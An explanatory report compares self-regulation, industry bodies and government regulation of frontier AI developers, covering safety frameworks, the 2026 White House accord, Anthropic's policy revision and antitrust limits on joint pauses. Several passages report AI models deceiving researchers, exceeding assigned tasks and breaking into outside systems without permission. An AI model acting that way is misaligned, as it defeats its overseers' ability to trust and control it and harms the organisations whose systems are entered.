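# Self-regulation, industry regulation and government regulation of AI developers

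## What self-regulation, industry regulation and government regulation mean for AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. The companies, their critics and governments disagree about who should set the safety rules for this work and who should enforce them. Each company can set and enforce its own rules, competing companies can do so together, or the state can do so. In mixed arrangements, private organisations do the daily work of regulating and the state supervises them.

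Zgaga and Thomann, in *Regulation in Public Policy*, define regulation as some actors setting rules that steer what others do, a definition that does not require a government. The term "self-regulation" is more ambiguous. As Ogus (1997) pointed out in *Self-Regulation*, it literally covers any standard a firm sets for itself, but lawyers normally mean a collective constraint that holds a firm to something it would not have done alone. The difference matters because a company can change a private promise more easily than a rule it shares with its rivals. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) makes the same distinction for AI, calling it an overstatement to treat individual developers' measures as industry-wide self-regulation.

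*Company self-governance* means that a single company writes, applies and can change its own safety rules. Its main document is usually a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *private industry body* is an organisation that competing companies set up and fund to make common rules without state supervision. *Government regulation* means rules made under public law and enforced by public authorities and courts.

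### The two mixed forms

A *supervised self-regulatory organisation* (SRO) is an industry body that regulates its members under government supervision. The law makes membership compulsory, and a government agency must approve the body's rules and penalties or can overturn them. Thomas (2026) takes the model from American finance in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Every US brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules of conduct, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and currently requires that a majority of FINRA's directors come from outside the industry. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal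 court.

The other mixed form is the *licensed private regulator*, a private firm or non-profit that the state authorises to check companies against goals the state has set. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic worked out the fullest version for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

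Five questions separate the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Who pays? | Who may leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-governance | The company | Its own staff, or outsiders it picks | Its own management and board | The company | The company, by changing its rules |
| Private industry body | The member companies together | The body, or auditors it certifies | The body, up to expulsion | The members | Any member |
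| Supervised SRO | The body, with the agency's approval | The body, with the agency behind it | The body; the agency and courts hear appeals | The members | Nobody who wants to stay in business |
| Licensed private regulator | The state sets goals; the private regulator sets the detailed requirements | The private regulator checks the company; the state checks the private regulator | The private regulator, with powers from the state; the state can revoke its licence | The company, as a customer | The company may switch regulators but must have one |
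| Government regulation | Legislatures and agencies | Public inspectors, or auditors the law requires | Agencies and courts | Mostly taxpayers | Nobody who operates in the country |

The regulated companies pay for their own regulation in every row but the last, so industry funding alone does not show whether a regulator is lenient or strict. It matters more whether a company can take its money to another regulator, which a brokerage that dislikes FINRA cannot do.

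Real laws do not always fit one category. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, discusses "meta-regulation", in which the state deliberately induces firms to write their own internal rules. A law that requires developers to write and publish a safety framework is an example. It is government regulation because a public authority can enforce it, but the company still supplies most of the content.

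### A model three weeks before launch

Suppose that three weeks before a developer's announced launch date, its new model scores above the danger level on a test of how much it helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. The engineers think extra safeguards will solve most of the problem, but they cannot promise to have it solved by the launch date. A rival plans to release a comparable model the same month.

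Under company self-governance, the chief executive makes the decision, perhaps with a safety committee or the board. The company's framework probably calls for stronger safeguards before release, and management may well follow it and delay. But management can also rerun the test under different conditions, conclude that the danger threshold was set too low, or amend the framework. If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its commitment and may lose staff and customers. It faces no legal penalty unless it misled someone in a way that existing law forbids, or a victim later sues.

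Under a private industry body, a company is also accountable to its rivals. A common rulebook sets the danger level, and the body or an auditor it has certified decides whether the new safeguards are good enough. A company that releases a model against that decision can lose its certificate or membership, which is a serious penalty only if large customers insist on the certificate. The company can also resign first. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on bodies of this type, treats antitrust law as the central legal limit on them. When a committee of competitors keeps a rival's product off the market, a court could suspect that it is protecting its members' sales rather than the public.

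Thomas works through almost exactly this case for a supervised SRO. Because of the high score, the company must run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results are poor, it must add safeguards or not release the model. If the company launches without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the SRO ignored the violation, the supervising agency could go to court itself, provided Congress had given it that power.

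Hadfield and Clark also use biological weapons as their worked example. In their invented case, the law requires each developer to have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming firm by a date the government has set. A red-teaming firm attacks a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. When granting licences, a government expert group asks whether the firm's work justifies "high confidence" that attackers could not get help with biological weapons from the model. The firm decides what the developer must fix, and a developer that ignores it faces whatever fines and requirements the government has authorised the firm to impose.

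A developer might look for the licensed firm with the least rigorous tests. Hadfield and Clark reply that firms would compete on cost and efficiency rather than rigour, because each must prove to the government that it achieves the required outcome. This is convincing for car accidents, which anyone can count, but less convincing for red-teaming, because nobody can count the attacks that a good firm prevented. Thomas raises a related objection that the expert group would have to duplicate the firms' work by developing and running its own tests to know whether their results are valid. Hadfield and Clark do expect the group to evaluate licensees often, at least in the beginning, so the disagreement is partly about whether two layers of testing are a waste or a safeguard.

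Under government regulation, the statute determines who decides on a release. If the law requires approval before release, an agency decides, and launching without approval is an offence for which a court can punish the company and order it to undo the launch. If the law only requires a published framework, the company decides, much as it would under self-governance, and the agency acts when the company departs from that framework. Either way, the agency needs people who can interpret the test results before the three weeks run out. Commenting on one blueprint for a federal release gate, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the gate would bind developers only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests AI models, allowed.

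### Four features any arrangement must cope with

Thomas lists four features of frontier AI that a regulator has to deal with. The list is useful, but he wrote it to argue for a supervised self-regulatory organization, and it suits that conclusion.

The first is the *race problem*. Each developer would accept more caution if its rivals did too, but a developer that is cautious alone releases later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also cites OpenAI, which shortened its safety testing before release. A company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for a choice it wanted to make anyway, so Anthropic's explanation is weaker evidence than Thomas takes it to be. But the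 incentive is real, and no company can remove it by changing its own rules.

Governments also know less about AI systems than the developers do. The details an inspector would need, such as training data, training methods and the results of safety tests, are trade secrets or known only to employees, whom governments struggle to hire at public salaries. But the developers may not know enough either. Hadfield and Clark point out that drug regulators can draw on centuries of accumulated methods, whereas many of the methods for predicting and constraining an AI system do not yet exist.

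AI also changes faster than the law, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. Hadfield and Clark first circulated their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, and the journal version appeared in 2026, several generations of models later. Legislation can take even longer. FINRA avoids some of this delay by putting minor rule changes into effect on publication, after which the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would let an AI body update its test benchmarks the same way.

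Some of the harms would be impossible to undo or compensate, so models have to be checked before release. Ordinary liability law lets people act first and makes them pay for damage afterwards, which works badly if the damage is an epidemic. A company cannot pay claims worth more than everything it owns, so it has reason to discount larger losses in advance. Recall may be impossible too. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center noted that once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, neither the company nor a government can do much to control its effects.

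The race problem and the danger of irreversible harm favour rules that bind every developer before launch, which only the state can guarantee. The other two features favour leaving the details to people close to the technology, most of whom work for the developers. Both mixed forms are attempts to combine binding rules with details set by these people.

Thomas's list leaves out who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is one of the main questions for Hadfield and Clark. They call the lack of public accountability in industry-made standards a "democratic deficit". In the invented example, a test can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but setting the danger level also requires a value judgement about how much help is too much, given how the model also helps medical research. Engineers on a standards committee have no public mandate to make that judgement.

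### Binding rules and independent checkers

People often confuse whether a company must obey the rules with whether the person checking the company is free of its influence. Both mandatory and voluntary rules can exist with or without an independent checker.

A company whose own staff test its models against a framework it can amend has neither binding rules nor an independent checker. The White House accord of September 2026 adds a checker but leaves the rules voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories agreed to work with an "independent external auditor". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the accord. A government can also act as a checker under voluntary rules. Forlini (2026)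 described a White House plan to vet frontier models before release in which companies could decline to take part.

Binding law can also rely on companies to assess themselves. Hadfield and Clark point out that the European Union's AI Act lets most providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, certify their own compliance. A legislature could make independent testing mandatory by forbidding release until a public laboratory had tested the model. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs to test.

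A rule's legal force and an auditor's independence both come in degrees. Ogus ranks rules by legal force, starting with formally binding rules, then codes that apply unless a firm can show it met the goal another way, then norms backed only by ostracism, and finally purely voluntary standards. An auditor's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor. An outside auditor whom the company chose and can drop next year is less independent than a tax inspector.

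### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, American frontier developers worked mainly under their own rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Congress had passed none of the several bills before it. One of them would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Some states had gone ahead with their own regulation despite federal opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus forming around one modest requirement, that developers implement and publish a safety framework.

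## The case for letting each company govern itself

Most of the case for company self-governance rests on the argument that developers know their own systems better than outsiders do. President Trump made this point after meeting technology executives at the White House in September 2026. According to Duball, he cited the models' complexity and told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." A developer's engineers have seen the model fail during training, and when a result puzzles them, they can design a new test and run it the same day. An outside inspector starts with whatever the company provides.

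Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures usually amend statutes. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, reaching version 3.4.

Speed matters more while the rules are still partly guesswork. Nobody has shown which safety methods work on the most capable models, which is some reason to let several companies try different ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an otherwise critical study, Wang, Huang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and keep to one set of practices in countries with different laws. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the companies' own frameworks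 later became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Defenders of self-regulation argue that a company left to itself has reason not to cut corners, because accidents can lose it customers and expose it to lawsuits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing that could value it above $2 trillion, and a company in that position has a lot to lose from one bad incident. Anthropic's prospectus, according to Duball, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-fraud statute and argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

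In the Trump administration's version of the argument, the government steps in after someone misuses a model. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers and said of people who misuse models, "we are going to nab them", naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has offered more guarded support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the administration's September accord with the companies "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

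One weakness in the argument from reputation is that customers can only punish what they hear about. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people with the knowledge were inside the company, as the argument assumes, but they did not make the decision. The public learned of the warnings because the newspaper had seen company emails. The threat of lawsuits is also hard to weigh in advance. Anthropic, for example, cited uncertainty in its prospectus about which laws would apply to harm from its chatbots.

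### From capability threshold to release decision

The leading developers have written commitments, called frontier safety frameworks, that set out what they will do. These frameworks are meant to settle how a company will respond to a dangerous test result before anyone has seen the result or is under pressure to meet a launch date.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open an unprecedented one.

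OpenAI places a model on this scale using automated tests that it can repeat often, backed by slower studies by experts. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

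In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had tested an upcoming model, Astra, over the past few days and had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A public agency would be unlikely to reach a finding like that in days and publish it the next morning. But OpenAI had also set the threshold and run the tests, and it would decide which safeguards were good enough. It launched GPT-6 Astra the following month.

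Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows similar steps under different names. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, it defines "Critical Capability Levels", tests models for early signs of approaching one, and has an internal body review a written safety case before launch. Anthropic's current policy is structured differently. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports on its models, with rules for when outside reviewers examine a report and how much they may see.

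All three companies control changes to their own frameworks. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint directors. The companies have also reserved the right to ask less of themselves if their rivals do less. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI warned that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to acknowledge the change publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

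One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the 2025 version was better organised than its predecessor and dealt better with the dangers of a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) inside the company. But OpenAI had mostly not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company can honestly report that it has followed a rule this loose, no matter what it does.

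Some of what the frameworks cover is no longer voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law, and the company is accountable mainly to itself for those.

The best evidence that self-governance can be enough came in late September, when *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned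 tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so it gave something up by withholding it.

It was also a fairly easy case. A model that deceives the people it works for and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had something new to sell. The harder case is a model that does exactly what customers ask and that they would happily pay for, but that would also help a very small number of them build a weapon. Delaying that model would lose the company sales, while most of the benefit would go to strangers.

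### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Self-governance became something close to official American policy on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model, when Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with executives of six companies. The signatories were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump wants federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) puts its length at two pages, one of them for signatures.

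Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
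2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working as intended and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The passage about hacking was written in response to recent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

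These would be real changes for a company that had no internal audit team or board committee for safety. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The wording that Webindia123 and Mascellino report includes no danger level at which a company must hold a model back, no deadline, and no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

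The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but Trump called it "morally binding". In remarks that Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) relayed from the Guardian, he compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". The comparison overstates the accord's force, since people can take a government to court for breaking its constitution. A signatory that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter more than it seems, given how much the companies want from Washington, but it depends on whether the president of the day cares.

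Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". The text is compatible with both views. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and they committed themselves to the four layers whether or not that happens. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. By December, three of the six were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

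### How companies kept their 2023 promises

American developers had made promises at the White House before. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, Nvidia among them, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. (Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the 2026 accord.)

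The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the companies' commitments. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They also promised rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what each new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research harms to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

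The Biden administration described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same subjects. Congress passed no such law. The commitments therefore became a test of how companies treat promises that nobody enforces, and Wang and colleagues set out to grade how well the companies had kept them.

They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if not.

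The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 included Meta and Nvidia, which both signed again in 2026.

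These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which is an imperfect guide to what they did. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, because a description would help thieves. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. Some were also a poor fit for several signatories, which mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect. A company might also publish a document and not do what it describes. The scores also do not show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have scored well for things it would have done anyway.

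Still, a promise that outsiders cannot check gives little support to the argument from reputation. Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that nobody created a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. They recommend that future commitments be precise about what counts as fulfilment, suited to the kind of company that signs them, and open to public verification, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. The 2026 accord suits its signatories better, because there are fewer of them and it covers only frontier models, but it is hardly more precise. An outside auditor is a step towards verification, but the public could verify compliance only if the company released the findings.

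In a later scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, independent experts grade developers on their safety practices as a whole, not only on their promises to the White House. No company earned better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were ahead of the rest. Expert grades are more subjective than yes-or-no indicators, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which could bias the scorecard. But the pattern resembles the one that Wang and colleagues found, with the largest frontier developers doing noticeably more than other companies and still falling well short of full marks.

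### Anthropic withdraws a guarantee

Anthropic's policy was, at least on paper, the strictest of the well-known frameworks, so its 2026 revision has become the main example for both sides. According to GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

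By 2025 this had become a detailed release rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if it had "implemented the ASL-3 Required Safeguards" and carried out a further assessment. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a package of protections against theft and misuse.

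The rule had an exception for cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the total danger, but it would have to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended the general guarantee. The policy now opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", a set of measures that Anthropic thinks every developer should adopt but does not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic does promise, on its own account, the roadmap, the risk reports and the external reviews. In an appendix on competitors, it also makes a narrower commitment to delay a dangerous model in some circumstances, chiefly when it believes it is ahead of its rivals.

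Anthropic (2026) described the new version of its policy as an effort to "improve the policy where necessary" and to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". This understates the change, which gave up a promise to stop, but the company also explained its reasons. It had hoped that its thresholds would help build agreement about the risks and prompt governments to act, but this had not happened at the federal level. Some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security that could withstand the best state hackers, looked impossible for a single company to achieve. The company also argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

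On the unfavourable reading, this is how self-governance fails. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that disadvantage became clear, without needing any outsider's agreement. Rivals deciding whether they can risk being cautious now know that even the developer with the strictest policy will not guarantee to wait, and the public knows that Anthropic could also withdraw the promises in version 3.4.

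On a favourable reading, Anthropic wrote its rule in 2023, when little was known, and assumed that other developers and governments would follow. When they did not, it changed a rule that no longer served its purpose. It published an explanation, and it now posts each new version with a marked-up comparison to the last. The risk reports and outside reviews give the public information that the old policy did not guarantee. The old promise had never been absolute, because it included an exception for reckless rivals. If a legislature had written the 2023 thresholds into law, it might have taken years to correct them.

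The favourable reading is reasonable as an account of one company's decision, but it gives much less support to self-governance as a system. If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, a well-meaning developer with a detailed policy and a board that took it seriously concluded that it could not promise restraint unless its competitors were restrained too. If the explanation is an excuse, the promise failed for a more ordinary reason. Either way, a company's own rules can lead to tests, published findings, quick corrections and sometimes a cancelled launch, but nothing in the record so far suggests they can guarantee a halt when a dangerous model would sell well and a rival is ready to sell one like it.

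## The case for an industry body run by the companies

Anthropic justified dropping its guarantee by arguing that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while its rivals carry on. An industry body could remove that reason by getting all the leading developers to accept the same danger levels and tests. Each could then hold back a risky model without losing the market to a less careful competitor.

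Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race problem to a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two developers with risky models may therefore both launch, even if both would have preferred to delay together for a month.

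A common rule changes this only if a company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose a company could earn an extra $300 million by skipping the required safeguards and launching a month early. If the body's auditor has a 50% chance of noticing the violation, and losing the body's certificate would cost the company $1 billion in contracts, cheating costs $500 million on average and the company does better to comply. If customers barely care about the certificate and losing it would cost only $100 million, the average cost falls to $50 million and the company profits by cheating. So the body needs auditors who would notice a violation and customers who would take their business elsewhere because of it.

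Even companies that want to pause need some assurance that the others are pausing too. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow. An industry body could send auditors into every member company and tell each member whether the others had complied.

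The companies could also improve their tests by sharing what they know. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that joint testing would expose blind spots specific to one laboratory, and that reports of near misses would keep one company from repeating another's mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but it concentrated on models they had already released.

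Some threats are hard for any one company to detect. Chinese laboratories have used deception to gain access to American models and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour could reveal such a campaign, but this evidence is scattered among many companies, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains.

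A private body can also start work without an act of Congress, and a new president cannot abolish it. After federal agencies issued guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, Congress took 20 months to pass a law letting companies share it, and Just Security treats that as quick.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers already have a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In its founding statement, the Forum called itself "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety" and promised a charter, an executive board and an advisory board whose members would have varied backgrounds.

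The Forum's members have used it mainly to share information and support research. The four founders created a fund for academic work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. The Meridian Institute hands out the money, with advice from a committee of outside experts, grant specialists and company representatives. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has also backed a formal American standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported in June that INCITS, an accredited standards committee, was developing it.

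The Forum cannot force a member to delay a model or fine a member for breaking a promise. Its six members got the six highest scores in the study of the 2023 White House commitments, but they are large companies with plenty of staff to write and publish policies, so membership may have had little to do with their scores.

The members have also avoided some subjects. Meserole testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

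### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026 three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, began planning a stronger body to set AI safety standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a self-regulatory body like FINRA.

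The three companies first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) had already reported that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

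By 24 September they had a provisional name for the body and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.

The working group had a list of possible leaders from both parties. It included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on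 the list.

The companies had left the hardest questions open, including the body's enforcement powers and membership rules. Some in the working group wanted the body to add its own tests because they doubted that the government's centre had the resources to keep up, but the group had not decided how to divide the work. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry.

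The Standards Authority would be structured like FINRA, but no law would require companies to join, so its penalties would depend on what members agreed to accept.

As of 6 December the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, chief executive, members or rules for the Standards Authority. The September accord with the White House has produced a second set of standards. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump had said of its signatories, "They're going to be policing each other." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that all six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Unless the Standards Authority opens very soon, the companies will have chosen their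 auditors before it can certify any.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they normally condemn an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, whatever the competitors' reasons for making it. A joint pause could fall under that rule, because it is formally a promise between competitors not to develop or sell certain products.

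A company that delays a model on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk grows as companies commit to more, as Felstead shows using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

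If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme raises few legal problems. If the companies sign an agreement to pause, a court could find it illegal per se. It would be easier to defend separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, but one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product. A plaintiff would also use the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective as evidence of an illegal agreement.

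Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years in court and triple damages.

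Other kinds of cooperation are on firmer ground.

| What competitors do together | How US antitrust law treats it |
|---|---|
| Share signs of cyberattacks | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts it |
| Do joint research and testing | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act provides for the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss |
| Write common standards | Courts generally apply the rule of reason; since 2004 the same act has also covered standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not the companies taking part |
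| Agree to delay or withhold products | No shelter: the act excludes agreements that restrict output |

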